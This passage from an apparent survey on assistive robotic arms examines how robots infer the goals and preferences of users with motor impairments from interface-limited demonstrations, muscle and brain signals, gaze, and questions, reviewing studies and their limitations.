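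A more cautious approach keeps every reward function that the demonstrations don't rule out. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), someone sets a limit in advance on how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best possible behaviour. The robot then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits.

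In the coffee example, a 75 percent spill falls short by 0.75 if the user wants the cup upright and by 0.25 if she wants to spill. If the declared limit is 0.8, both goals remain possible. If it is 0.5, only spilling does, so overestimating her ability recreates the original error. The robot doesn't need to know which motions she can make, but someone has to know roughly how far short of her goal her limits leave her. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible reward functions. They also construct cases where methods based on β or on ranking demonstrations stay wrong while theirs comes arbitrarily close to the right set. They tested the approach on grid worlds and language models, but not on assistive arms.

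Other methods estimate abilities directly. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as whether they can pick things up in the kitchen. The robot proposes many lists, plans how the team would do the task under each, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. In a simulated household with 20 abilities, its estimates were almost perfect after five tasks.

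The household experiment also compared overestimating a partner's abilities with underestimating them. An "optimistic" robot assumed that its partner could do everything and never corrected this assumption. A "pessimistic" robot assumed that its partner had only the abilities it had seen, and improved slowly as it saw more. This supports the view that underestimates are easier to correct, at least when the robot can observe each ability separately.

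Real people were harder to model. Fifteen participants played a cooking game in which the researchers had disabled some of their actions. The original method often rejected the correct list of abilities because participants didn't follow the plan it expected. Comparing their behaviour with a range of plans reduced the share of abilities it misjudged from 46–75 percent to 27–39 percent, which is still poor. In two of the game's three versions, participants lacked three of the ten abilities, so a robot that assumed they had all ten would have misjudged 30 percent. The improved method misjudged 29 percent in one of these versions and 27 percent in the other.

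These estimates also require the robot to already know the goal and the reward function. Tisnikar and colleagues leave the problem of inferring abilities and preferences together for future work. The robots that Ye and colleagues studied also knew the goal of each demonstration. A robot arm succeeded at 85 percent of new carrying tasks after inferring its partner's physical limits, and at none when it ignored them. Information about ability is therefore valuable, but the robot in this experiment could infer it only because it already knew what its partner wanted.

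Some research instead tries to recover or improve on the motion itself. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) considers actions the person may have intended but didn't show, and *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* has the robot look for faster ways to reach the demonstrated goal.

Clinical tests could provide information about a user's abilities without demonstrations. *GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) predicts which positions a person's right arm can reach from scores that occupational therapists already collect. The researchers trained their model on eleven people, who wore resistance bands in three of four conditions to imitate limited movement. An occupational therapist who worked with the researchers confirmed that the measurements closely resembled those of care recipients, but the training data included no care recipients.

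A model like this could help a robot rule out alternatives that the user can't produce. Because the scores don't come from her demonstrations, her preferences can't distort them in the same way. But she may be able to reach a joystick and still lack the strength to pull it back, so knowing where she can put her hand isn't enough to determine which commands she can give.

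## Can the limits of the interface be removed from a demonstration?

The limits of an interface are easier to determine than those of a user's body, because whoever set up the interface also wrote its mode table. Barsoum and colleagues use that table to edit the user's demonstrations. A sip-and-puff user can move the arm in only one direction at a time, but the robot has no such limit when it moves by itself. Their method identifies movements the interface forced the user to make one after another and lets the robot make them together.

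Guiding the arm by hand would avoid the problem, since the person can control all its directions of motion at once. But *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares teaching methods, points out that hand-guiding requires a user who can comfortably move the robot. Many people with severe motor impairments therefore have to teach through the interface they have.

### Merging what the interface kept apart

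For each moment of a demonstration, the robot records the state of the arm, the directions that the current control mode lets the user operate, and relevant facts about the surroundings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The method then edits the recording in four steps:

1. It cuts the recording wherever the user changed mode. It drops modes that she only passed through on the way to another, and segments shorter than about a second, which are probably accidents.
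2. It flags segments that the surroundings or the task might explain. In the experiments, it flagged a segment if the hand came within a set distance of an obstacle, or if the gripper opened or closed.
3. It merges neighbouring segments if neither has a flag. To do this, it stretches the shorter one to last as long as the longer one, then combines the two movements.
4. It repeats this until no pair is left to merge.

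Suppose a sip-and-puff user moves the arm 40 centimetres along y in 4 seconds, then 30 centimetres along x in 3 seconds. The method stretches the second movement to 4 seconds and runs both together, so the hand travels 50 centimetres diagonally in 4 seconds instead of 70 centimetres in 7 seconds. If the user's third movement were to raise the arm for 2 seconds, the next round would merge that in, and the whole movement would still take 4 seconds.

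The method checks for obstacles along the original segments, but the diagonal passes through space that neither covers. In this example, a glass on the diagonal could be 17 centimetres from both segments. If the set distance were 10 centimetres, the method would flag neither segment, and the merged movement would hit the glass. The robot should also check the new path before following it.

### The same corner with two interfaces

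Barsoum and colleagues' example of the path that runs along y and then along x shows why the method has to take the interface into account. With the two-axis joystick, x and y share a mode, so the user never changes mode on this path, and the method treats it as one segment and keeps the corner. With sip-and-puff, x and y are separate modes, so the method cuts the path at the corner and merges the halves into a diagonal. The difference is justified because only the joystick user could have taken the diagonal.

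The method can also remove a corner that a joystick user intended. In the mode table given earlier, height is in a different mode from x and y. Someone who lifts a full cup straight up before moving it sideways has to change mode in between, so the method may merge the two movements into a slope, even though lifting the cup first is a sensible way to carry it.

The method can also make the opposite mistake, because the mode table describes the interface and not the person using it. Suppose a user can push a joystick forwards and sideways but can't hold it at an angle. She also has to go along y and then along x, but the method keeps the corner as though she had chosen it, so the original error remains when the limit comes from the user's body.

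### Six tasks and one demonstrator

Barsoum and colleagues tested the method with the xArm7, a seven-jointed arm, on the six tasks in the table below. The cup had to end up upside down at the other end of the workspace. The peg was a highlighter pen that had to fit into a pipe with a few millimetres to spare.

The only demonstrator was one of the authors, who repeated each task with each interface until reaching five successes or 20 attempts. Sip-and-puff produced only one successful demonstration of pouring and three of cutting. The researchers deliberately kept the numbers small because a person with a severe impairment can't give many demonstrations.

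| Task | Joystick, before and after editing (seconds) | Sip-and-puff, before and after editing (seconds) | Did the robot succeed after learning from edited demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move and turn over a cup | 46.7, 30.5 | 44.5, 29.7 | No |
| Pour cereal | 50.1, 38.3 | 37.9, 28.2 | No |
| Put a peg in a hole | 11.3, 9.3 | 16.8, 10.4 | No |
| Stir with a whisk | 46.4, 36.7 | 24.5, 15.9 | Yes |
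| Brush hair | 17.7, 13.5 | 16.3, 11.7 | Yes |
| Cut tofu | 21.3, 13.9 | 18.3, 12.3 | Yes |

On average, editing reduced the time by 25.9 percent with the joystick and 33.4 percent with sip-and-puff, and shortened the path by 11.5 and 23.6 percent, respectively. The larger gains with sip-and-puff make sense, because that interface makes users perform more movements separately. An ordinary smoothing filter left the times unchanged and shortened the paths by only 0.5 and 3.1 percent, so treating the corners as noise would not have helped much.

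However, these gains follow almost directly from the procedure. Making two movements together takes less time than making them in turn, and a diagonal path is shorter than the two sides of a corner. The percentages therefore measure how much the method merged, not whether the result was closer to what the demonstrator wanted. Barsoum and colleagues describe the edited motions as respecting user preferences, but they did not ask users to judge them. They plan to do so in a study with people who would use such arms.

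They also trained small neural networks to imitate the demonstrations. On the xArm7, networks trained on the unedited demonstrations completed all six tasks, while those trained on the edited ones completed only three. In the cup and cereal tasks, the arm reached its joint limits. In the peg task, it missed the hole after learning from sip-and-puff demonstrations and hit the pipe after learning from joystick ones.

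An unedited demonstration at least proves that the arm can make the movement, whereas the arm may never have made a merged movement. The joint problem did not occur on a second arm, a Jaco, whose joints can turn many times. It completed all three tasks that the researchers tried (the cup, the peg and a longer version of stirring) with both kinds of demonstration. So editing made the motions faster, but it didn't enable either arm to complete a task that it couldn't learn from the unedited demonstrations.

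Pouring is probably where merging is riskiest. A sip-and-puff user has to carry the cereal box to the bowl and then tilt it, because moving and tilting are in different modes. If the method merges the two, the box starts to tip before it reaches the bowl. The method could avoid this by flagging the bowl as a nearby obstacle, but its rule for recognising what the task requires is based only on the gripper. The experiments don't settle this, because the edited pour stopped at a joint limit and the researchers did not try pouring on the Jaco.

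The demonstrator's skill also matters. The author took about 45 seconds to move and turn over the cup by sip-and-puff, while the man with a spinal cord injury described earlier needed seven to nine minutes per run of a different cup task. His demonstrations would contain many more wrong turns and corrections, which the method could treat as parts of the intended path. Barsoum and colleagues expect demonstrations from such users to be a hard test for the method.

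### Rewarding progress instead of actions

The method in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* uses the demonstration to learn what progress towards the goal looks like, then lets the robot find its own way to reach the goal by trial and error. It doesn't edit the demonstration or need a mode table.

The robot first gives each state in a demonstration a score, which depends on how soon the demonstrator reached the goal from there:

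f(s_t) = δ^(T − t)

Here s_t is the state at step t, which might include the positions of the hand and the cup. T is the last step, and δ is a number slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, the score is 1 at the goal, 0.60 ten steps before it, and 0.21 thirty steps before it. The reward for moving from one state to the next is the change in score, f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t). This reward depends only on the states, so the robot can earn it with movements that the demonstrator could not make.

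A neural network learns these scores, but it also has to score states that no demonstration contains. An earlier version of the approach gave all such states a score of zero, which discouraged the robot from leaving the demonstrated path, even for a shortcut.

The newer method first estimates how uncertain the network's score for a state is. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the scores vary. If they vary no more than the scores for the demonstrated state with the most variation, the robot treats the score as reliable.

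When the robot passes from one trusted state to another, the method fills in the scores between them. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 30 steps before the goal, takes five steps across unfamiliar space, and rejoins the path 10 steps before the goal. The method spreads the 20 steps of progress evenly over the five, so each counts as four demonstrated steps:

| Steps taken on the shortcut | Equivalent steps left to the goal | Score |
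|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.60 |

The shortcut now earns a reward at every step, but early in training the method sets most of these filled-in scores to zero and phases them in gradually. Without this, the robot relied too heavily on its early guesses and failed to learn to pick up an object in simulation.

The researchers tested the method in a grid world where the demonstrator could move in four directions and the robot in eight. The demonstrator took 32 steps, and the shortest possible route was 24 steps. The robot averaged 25.2 steps with this method and more than 32 with every other method they tried.

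In a simulated maze, the demonstrator's maximum acceleration was a tenth of the robot's. The demonstrator averaged 264 steps and the robot about 100. The earlier method, which gave unfamiliar states a score of zero, averaged 113, so most of the gain came from rewarding progress, and filling in scores for those states added only a little. In the grid world, where the shortcut lay far from the demonstrated path, the robot found it only when those scores were filled in.

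The researchers also tried the method on a real arm that had to grasp and lift a cube. People gave the demonstrations in simulation, using a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. A robot that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds, and one trained with the new method took 12. That is about eight times as fast, although the abstract gives the figure as ten times.

The arm learned from 550 demonstrations, which would take a sip-and-puff user more than 18 hours at two minutes each. The method may not always need so many, since one demonstration was enough in the grid world, and 200 worked about as well as the original 800 in the maze. But the robot also needs somewhere to practise, and this one practised in simulation before using the real arm.

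### How much of the demonstration each method trusts

Barsoum and colleagues' method relies on most of what the user did, keeping how far she moved the arm in each direction and changing only which movements happen together. The goal-proximity method relies mainly on where she ended up. Its rewards along a route add up to the score of the last state minus the score of the first, so any two routes from the same start to the goal earn the same total. But the robot's objective gives less weight to later rewards, so once the robot has scores for both routes, it favors the one that arrives sooner.

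This makes the goal-proximity method more flexible, because it can find a route very different from the user's, and it works whether the interface limited her direction, her speed or both. But it can also discard more of what she wanted. For example, if she carried a cup around a laptop to protect it from spills, the reward wouldn't discourage the robot from passing over the laptop if that were a faster way to the same end point.

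The method also needs a clear goal state, which the researchers list as a limitation. Each stir returns the whisk to where it started, so its position doesn't show how much stirring is left. Barsoum and colleagues' method can still edit a demonstration of stirring, because it doesn't need to measure progress.

Both methods assume that the user succeeded. The goal-proximity method assumes that she reached the correct goal and did as well as the interface allowed. If a user tries to keep the cup upright but spills 75 percent of the coffee, and the recorded state includes the coffee, the robot learns to deliver a quarter-full cup faster than she did. Barsoum and colleagues' method would keep the tilt in her demonstration. Unlike Jonnavittula and Losey's method, neither compares her demonstration with simpler motions, so neither can infer that she was trying to spill less.

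### When the user wanted to go slowly

In some of the simulated arm tasks, the goal-proximity researchers limited the demonstrator to 5 or 10 percent of the robot's range of movement to imitate people who keep a fast robot slow for safety and reliability. The method then treats the slowness as a constraint to remove. That may be reasonable once a factory robot has proved reliable, but when a robot is bringing a fork to someone's mouth, the slowness may be part of what the user wants.

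Other work on robot learning often treats a slow demonstration as a defect. *SAIL* (2025) has robots perform learned tasks up to 3.2 times as fast as people demonstrated them, and industrial automation is one of its main uses. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) predicts how fast quicker demonstrators would move along the same path. Applied to a user with a motor impairment, this method would compare her with people who can do more and assume that she would move at their pace if she could.

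*DemoSpeedup* (2025) is more selective. It assumes that precision matters in the parts of a task where demonstrators vary little, and speeds up mainly the rest, such as moving through free air towards an object. But moving towards a person's face also involves moving through free air, and may be uncomfortable at high speed even where it needs little precision, which may be everywhere but the last few centimetres.

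There is good evidence that people care how close a robot comes and how fast it moves. In *CALM* (2026), 41 people chose the factors that had affected when they stopped an approaching robot. The most common choices were distance (95 percent) and speed (85 percent). The feeding robot in *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) could have moved faster, but its designers chose a speed that would feel safe and comfortable to users as the fork approached.

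A slower robot isn't always better, though. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), people with motor impairments were satisfied with the robot's speed on average. One woman felt threatened when the arm approached her, while a man who used the robot at home wanted it to feed him faster. The researchers suggest making the speed adjustable.

The same person may also want different things at different meals. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. Some wanted the robot to withdraw immediately after each bite when they had company, and some said that how they wanted to interact with it would change with their energy during the day. A robot that always looks for the fastest motion can't follow such preferences, even if that motion suits most people.

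The way people want a robotic arm to move near them can closely resemble the motion an interface forces on it. Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026), in *SRL Proxemics*, studied 18 people who wore a pair of robotic arms on their backs. A hidden operator moved the arms according to rules that each participant had set. Participants widely preferred the arms to pause before entering a sensitive area, such as the space around the face, then move, then pause again. One said, "A short stop before coming in helps me brace." A robotic arm controlled by sip-and-puff also stops and starts, because it stays still whenever the user changes mode.

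Zhou and colleagues did not recruit people with motor impairments. Their participants preferred curved approaches, which need several directions at once, unlike the motion that sip-and-puff produces, and some disliked an arm that crept or hovered. Merging might give a user with these preferences the curve she wants but remove her pauses. If she stops halfway along y and the method merges that segment with a movement along x, the arm keeps moving along x while she pauses.

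Barsoum and colleagues' method would leave a segment unchanged if it treated the face as an obstacle and the arm came close enough to it. But 17 of the 18 participants in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted the arm to stay about an arm's length from their head. A distance chosen only to prevent collisions would probably be much shorter, so the method could merge movements that are safe but bring the arm closer than users want.

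### When the preference matches the constraint

Barsoum and colleagues acknowledge that a sip-and-puff user may have wanted to move along y and then x. Their method can't identify these cases, and they leave the problem to future work.

More demonstrations wouldn't help. Sip-and-puff users make the corner whether they want it or not, so seeing more corners doesn't change the robot's belief about what they want. In the same way, "forward" was no evidence about which cup a user wanted if she couldn't signal "right".

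So the robot has no evidence either way about whether she wanted the corner, but merging the segments treats it as unwanted. The method is meant to correct the error of ignoring the interface and treating everything she did as wanted. It makes the reverse error by treating whatever the interface would have made her do anyway as unwanted.

Whether merging is still worthwhile depends on how often users want the corner and how much they would mind losing it. If the arm crosses an empty table, a wrong merge probably does little harm, and a correct one saves time on every reach. If the corner kept hot coffee away from the user's lap, even a small chance that she meant it could be a good reason to keep it.

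The method ignores some evidence in the recording. A sip-and-puff user can choose which direction to take first. If the arm starts in the x mode, going along x first takes one mode switch, while going along y first takes two, because she has to switch to y and then back. A user who makes the extra switch may have a reason, such as keeping the arm away from a laptop near the corner of the other route.

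Suppose the extra switch lowers a user's utility by 1 unit, and going along y first raises it by 3 units if she wants to avoid the laptop. At β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that she goes along y first 88 percent of the time, while a user who doesn't care does so 27 percent of the time. Seeing her go along y first once would raise the robot's belief that she wants to avoid the laptop from 50 to 77 percent. But if each movement runs at a steady speed, merging the movements turns both orders into the same diagonal, which takes the arm closer to the laptop than she did.

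The order is less informative when the route the user wants also takes the fewest switches. If the arm starts in the y mode, she would probably move along y first whether or not she cared about the laptop, and repeating the demonstration would add little information.

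## Is there better evidence of intent than the movements a user can make?

If "forward" is the only command a user can give, it is no evidence of which cup she wants, however the robot analyses it. The robot can create a situation in which she would use different available commands for different goals, or it can look for evidence in her muscle and brain activity, her gaze or her answers to questions.

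### Choosing the mode that separates the goals

Gopinath and Argall (2020) observe in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* that a user's commands reveal more about her goal in some control modes than in others. Suppose each mode moves the arm along one line, and a cup stands ahead of the arm and to the left, with a bowl equally far ahead and to the right. In the forward mode, the user would move forward for either object, but in the sideways mode she would move left for the cup and right for the bowl. A robot unsure of her goal can therefore switch her into the sideways mode and learn from her next movement.

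To compare modes, the robot simulates a steady movement along each line and updates its belief as though the user had commanded that movement. It then scores the result:

D_k = w · (Γ_k · Λ_k · Ω_k) + (1 − w) · Υ_k

Here k is the line of movement. The first three terms describe the robot's belief after a short movement:

- Γ is the probability of the most likely goal.
- Λ is the sum of the differences in probability between all pairs of goals.
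- Ω is the lead of the most likely goal over the second.

Υ measures how much the goals' probabilities move apart per unit of distance if the movement continues. The weight w balances the short and long term, and Gopinath and Argall set it to 0.5.

With some invented beliefs, the scores for the cup and the bowl look like this:

| Simulated movement | Cup and bowl after 10 cm | Cup and bowl after 20 cm | Γ · Λ · Ω | Υ per 10 cm | Score |
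|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 80%, 20% | 95%, 5% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Right | 20%, 80% | 5%, 95% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The robot adds the scores for both directions along each line, then adds the line totals in each mode. The sideways mode gets 0.59 and the forward mode gets 0, so the robot chooses the sideways mode.

In principle, this could help even a user with only one movement command. Suppose she can puff softly but can't sip, and a soft puff moves the arm forwards in one mode and right in the other. In the sideways mode she would puff only if she wanted the bowl, so a puff would be good evidence for the bowl and a long pause would be weak evidence for the cup. But when the user gives no command, Gopinath and Argall's robot shifts its estimate back towards even odds, because she may be resting. The robot also calculates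 the score as if she could move the arm both ways along every line, so it may choose a mode in which she can't make the informative movement.

Eight people tried the method on a six-jointed arm, using a two-axis joystick and a head array. They reached for one of five objects, and in a harder task they poured out a cup and put it down in a particular place. The robot always helped them towards its best guess of the goal. In some trials, participants could press a button to switch to the most informative mode, and had to do so at least once.

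With the head array, the option significantly reduced button presses. With the joystick, participants switched modes less often themselves, but their requests to the robot cancelled out the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants succeeded in 92.5 percent of trials with the option and 97.9 percent without it, but only 14 trials failed in total, so the difference could be due to chance.

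Participants often requested a mode and then left it without moving the arm, which gave the robot nothing to learn from. Gopinath and Argall suggest that participants didn't understand how their movements would help the robot. The robot also took more than two seconds to choose a mode. Participants strongly preferred having the option, but only four of the eight found it user-friendly. Gopinath and Argall left a larger study with people who have motor impairments to later work.

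### Allowing for noise in the signal

A mode that separates the goals is of little use if the user's commands don't register reliably. Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, therefore replaced the four-part score with mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

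I(s) = Σ b(g) · Σ P(m | g, s) · log [P(m | g, s) / P(m | s)]

The first sum runs over the goals g and the second over the measured commands m. The variable s is a possible arm position and control mode, and b(g) is the robot's current belief in goal g. P(m | g, s) is the probability of measuring command m from a user who wants g. It includes the two personal tables described earlier, which describe how well she knows the controls and how reliably her breath produces each command.

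With base-2 logarithms, information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely goals. In the cup and bowl example, the user's next command carries no information in the forward mode. In the sideways mode, it carries 1 bit if her sips and puffs always register correctly, 0.53 bits if 10 percent of them register as the opposite command, and 0.12 bits if 30 percent do. If only one signal ever registers, the information is zero in every mode, so the robot can calculate that switching modes won't help her.

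This robot can move the arm as well as change the mode. It takes turns with the user, who gives the robot its turn by pausing for about two seconds. If the robot is unsure of the goal, it moves to the nearby position and mode where the user's next command should be most informative, with some preference for positions close to the likely goals. Otherwise it moves towards its best guess.

Nine people used a sip-and-puff interface to steer a simulated point robot to one of three or four goals. In the comparison condition, the robot always used its turn to move towards its best guess of the goal. When it sought information instead, participants switched modes less often (p < 0.01), needed fewer turns (p < 0.001) and finished sooner (p < 0.05). Their reported workload did not change significantly.

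Participants thought the information-seeking robot worked out their goal faster, but the other robot helped them reach it more effectively. This partly supports Javdani and colleagues' worry that moves made only to gather information would annoy users. The user also can't interrupt the robot during its turn. The robot assumes that she wants the shortest path with the fewest mode switches, so if she steers around a laptop, it may infer the wrong goal whichever mode she is in.

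### Reading attempts that don't become movements

To select a mode, the user still has to give a command that the robot can detect. Electromyography (EMG) measures the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin, and it can sometimes detect an attempted movement even when the limb doesn't move. If a user tries to push a joystick to the right and fails, the joystick records nothing, but her forearm muscles may still produce a signal.

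In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) built fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes for each forearm. They tested how well a neural network could recognise attempted hand and wrist gestures in two men, aged 39 and 74, with spinal cord injuries at the neck. The younger man, who had the more severe paralysis, then used the sleeves at home for 12 days to control a wheeled robot that had an arm.

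Yang and colleagues first gave him five gestures per arm: rest, wrist forward, wrist back, and turning the wrist either way. The network recognised his right-arm gestures only 76.6 percent of the time, so they reduced that arm's set to three. With the final set, accuracy on prompted gestures averaged 90.9 percent for the left arm and 98.0 percent for the right. The robot acted only when at least six of the last 11 readings agreed, which almost eliminated false commands in a separate test.

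He completed 11 tasks over the 12 days, including drinking from a cup, wiping his face, scratching his shoulder and photographing his aquarium. Each took between two and thirteen minutes. He repeated the drinking task daily for the last seven days, and his time on it without software assistance fell by about 33 seconds a day.

Training the network took him about half an hour each day, and the researchers typically had to retrain it twice a day because a sleeve had shifted or its contact with the skin had changed. After a night without sleep, he seemed to miss several of the training prompts. If the network treats a missed prompt as an example of the gesture, it learns the wrong pattern.

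The sleeves enlarged this man's choice set by adding commands that he could not have given with a joystick. But he still had to switch between three control modes, and the link between gestures and robot movements was a convention, so bending the wrist back is no more direct evidence of wanting a cup than a soft puff is. Someone who has stopped attempting a movement because it never works will produce neither a muscle signal nor a puff for it. The study also had only one user, at home, and tested whether he could control the robot, not whether the robot could infer his preferences.

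### Brain responses to a robot's mistakes

A user can also judge motions that the robot makes by itself. Her physical limits then matter much less because she doesn't have to demonstrate the motions.

Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, obtained such judgements from error-related potentials. These are brief changes in the brain's electrical activity that occur when something doesn't match a person's expectations. People produce them involuntarily, and electrodes on the scalp can detect them.

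Thirteen people without disabilities took part. In the first experiment, eight of them watched a robot arm move across a table past a wine glass. In the second, the other five directed it to pick up objects and place them among obstacles. All of them first went through about 400 robot motions with randomly chosen settings and released a joystick whenever they expected a collision. A decoder learned to recognise their brain activity at those moments.

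The robot then used inverse reinforcement learning to work out how each person wanted it to pass obstacles. It weighted each motion by 1 minus the decoder's probability of an error signal, so a motion with a 20 percent chance of an error signal counted four times as much as one with an 80 percent chance. The reward function depended on distance from the obstacle, and the robot learned a ring around the glass where each person liked the arm to pass.

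The system needed only three to five motions to start. In the first experiment, participants corrected 27 percent of the earlier motions and 3 percent of the later ones. In the second, corrections fell from 21 to 8 percent. The learned paths also differed between people; one participant's path passed closer to the glass than another's.

However, the earlier motions had random settings, and some hit the glass. Any robot that learned to keep a sensible distance would have needed fewer corrections, so the drop in corrections doesn't show how much the brain signals contributed. A comparison with one fixed, sensible distance for everyone would have been more informative.

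The decoder also classified only about 70 percent of motions correctly while the arm was moving. Suppose it detects 70 percent of the motions a user dislikes and wrongly flags 30 percent of the rest. If she dislikes a quarter of all motions, she dislikes only 44 percent of the flagged motions. Once the robot has improved and she dislikes one in ten, that figure falls to 21 percent. Stopping the arm at every flag would therefore be frustrating, but errors partly cancel out when the robot learns from several weighted motions. In one case, the decoder gave three similar motions weights of 0.91, 0.81 and 0.35, and the learned path still stayed close to the good motions.

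People who can't use a joystick might still be able to use this method. In a control experiment, someone else held the joystick, and participants' brain responses to bad motions were not significantly different from those recorded when participants held it themselves. But the decoder needs labelled examples. Participants in the control experiment provided them by judging each motion after it ended, which a user could perhaps do by speech or with a single switch.

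*Feel Your Reach* describes an experiment in which eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight without disabilities controlled a robot arm. The injured group's error signals were weaker on average and varied more, but detection worked better than chance for people in either group whose signals were clear. Detection also needed no calibration beforehand, which would spare users the hundreds of training motions.

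More recent work has extended the idea to harder tasks. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a seven-jointed arm learned faster to reach past obstacles when it received feedback from decoded brain signals than when it was rewarded only for success. But in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) found only 13 studies of human-robot collaboration using these signals that met their criteria, all in laboratories. Average accuracy in detecting the signals ranged from 54 to 87.2 percent.

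Achanccaray and colleagues also report that boredom and a high mental workload weaken the signal, so a user who produces no error signal may be happy with the motion or may just be bored. A robot that treats the missing signal as approval makes much the same mistake as one that treats a missing "right" command as a preference for the left. An error signal can also mislead, because it marks surprise but doesn't show whether the arm was too close, too fast or merely doing something new.

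### Looking at an object without choosing it

A user who can't steer the robot to the right can often still look at a cup on the right. People tend to look at an object before they interact with it, so gaze can reveal a goal before the arm has moved. But they also look at obstacles, at the robot's hand and at whoever is talking to them. If the robot treats these glances as choices, it makes false selections, which researchers call the Midas touch problem.

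The usual remedy for accidental selections is to make the user hold her gaze on the target. Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2024), in *A scoping review of gaze and eye tracking-based control methods*, report that a well-chosen hold time of about 200 to 700 milliseconds reduces these errors. A longer time should prevent more of them, but it makes every deliberate selection slower. Of the 39 articles they reviewed, only six included disabled participants.

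In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026), the same researchers attached small pictures to objects, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup. The user selects a task by looking at its picture, which is harder to select by accident because it is smaller than the object. Looking at the picture also distinguishes drinking from the cup from filling it, which looking at the cup alone would not.

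The system sent the robot the correct choice of object and task about 97 percent of the time when both cameras had a clear view. However, the only participant was a member of the research team, and the test involved no robot motion. When the participant faced away from the objects in front of the robot, the system should have sent nothing, but it sent a selection in 45 of 95 cases. A user who turned to talk to someone across the room could therefore trigger a task with the wrong object.

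In *MindEye-OmniAssist* (2025), the system estimates which object in view the user wants to interact with, says its guess aloud, and lets her correct it with an eye movement before the robot acts. This is a sensible use of gaze, since a wrong guess leads to one correction instead of a wrong reach. But looking at a cup reveals little about how she wants the arm to carry it.

### Asking the user

Users can often tell the robot what they want. In the coffee example, the robot could ask whether the user meant to spill. If she answers correctly 95 percent of the time, one answer raises the robot's confidence from 50 to 95 percent, and the robot doesn't have to assume anything about how well she can hold a cup level.

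The form of the question matters a great deal. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. They asked about its speed, its distance from the user and how often it should announce what it was doing, using three methods:

| Method | Average time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 minutes 10 seconds | Yes |
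| Free comments | 6 minutes 16 seconds | Yes |
| Choosing between pairs of behaviours | 30 minutes, the limit | No, about 41 of 153 pairs |

Participants found free comments much less tiring than comparing pairs, and less mentally and physically demanding than even the questionnaire. A comment can also give a reason that neither a joystick command nor an error signal would show, such as that the robot scared the user because it was too fast. A language model turned the comments into rules for the robot, and participants largely approved of the results.

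These were reactions to videos, though, and people may feel differently when a real arm approaches them. Shankar and colleagues also included only people who could speak or type. People who communicate through a slow or unreliable device might find it harder to give a long comment than a yes or no, and device errors could change the meaning of their answers.

A robot that asks too often is tiresome as well. *PACT* (2026) proposes a measure that weighs correct help against the number of questions:

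U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that gives the right help in 80 percent of steps without asking anything scores 0.80. One that asks a question every five steps and is right 95 percent of the time scores slightly lower, at 0.79. But this measure counts every question the same, whether the user answers with a word or scrolls through a menu by breath. It also counts every mistake the same, whether the arm drifts a centimetre or tips hot coffee into the user's lap. A robot for someone who answers by breath should probably save its questions for cases like the spilled coffee, where a mistake would matter and more demonstrations would not reveal what the user wants.

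## Can past behaviour or pretrained models fill in what the user cannot express?

A robot needs to ask fewer questions if it starts with a good prior, which is its belief about the goal before the user's first command. Most of the examples so far treated every goal as equally likely at the start, but a robot could do better by using what the same user did yesterday, or what people generally do with the objects on the table. It could also use recorded motions to change what the joystick does, so that a simple signal produces a more useful movement.

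### Learning from repetition

People open the same fridge every day. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, use this repetition to provide help without a list of goals. Their robot records the arm's positions and the user's commands each time, then trains three neural networks on the recordings:

1. The first recognises the task. It compresses the positions and commands so far into a few numbers, z, that stand for what the user is doing.
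2. The second replicates it. Given z and the arm's position, it predicts the command the user gave at this point in the past, and the robot uses this prediction as its own command.
3. The third decides when to return control. It learns to distinguish the recorded behaviour from randomly deformed versions of it, which stand in for unfamiliar behaviour.

The third network sets α, the robot's share of control. The robot takes over more of the movement if the user's latest command looks familiar, and lets her steer if it looks new.

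Jonnavittula and colleagues leave the robot's own commands out of the recordings so that the robot can't treat its help as evidence of what the user wants. But the recordings still include the arm's positions, which the robot's help changes, so leaving out the commands probably weakens the feedback loop described earlier without removing it.

In SARI's first user study, ten people without disabilities steered a seven-jointed arm with a handheld joystick. When both possible goals were known in advance, SARI saved about as much effort as a Bayesian method that had a list of the goals. Participants then taught SARI two new tasks, reaching for a cup and opening a drawer. After six repetitions, opening the drawer took significantly less steering than without help (p < 0.001). The drawer wasn't on the Bayesian method's list, so when a user steered towards it, the robot inferred with high confidence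 that the goal was a nearby notepad, and the user and robot pushed against each other until the arm was stuck.

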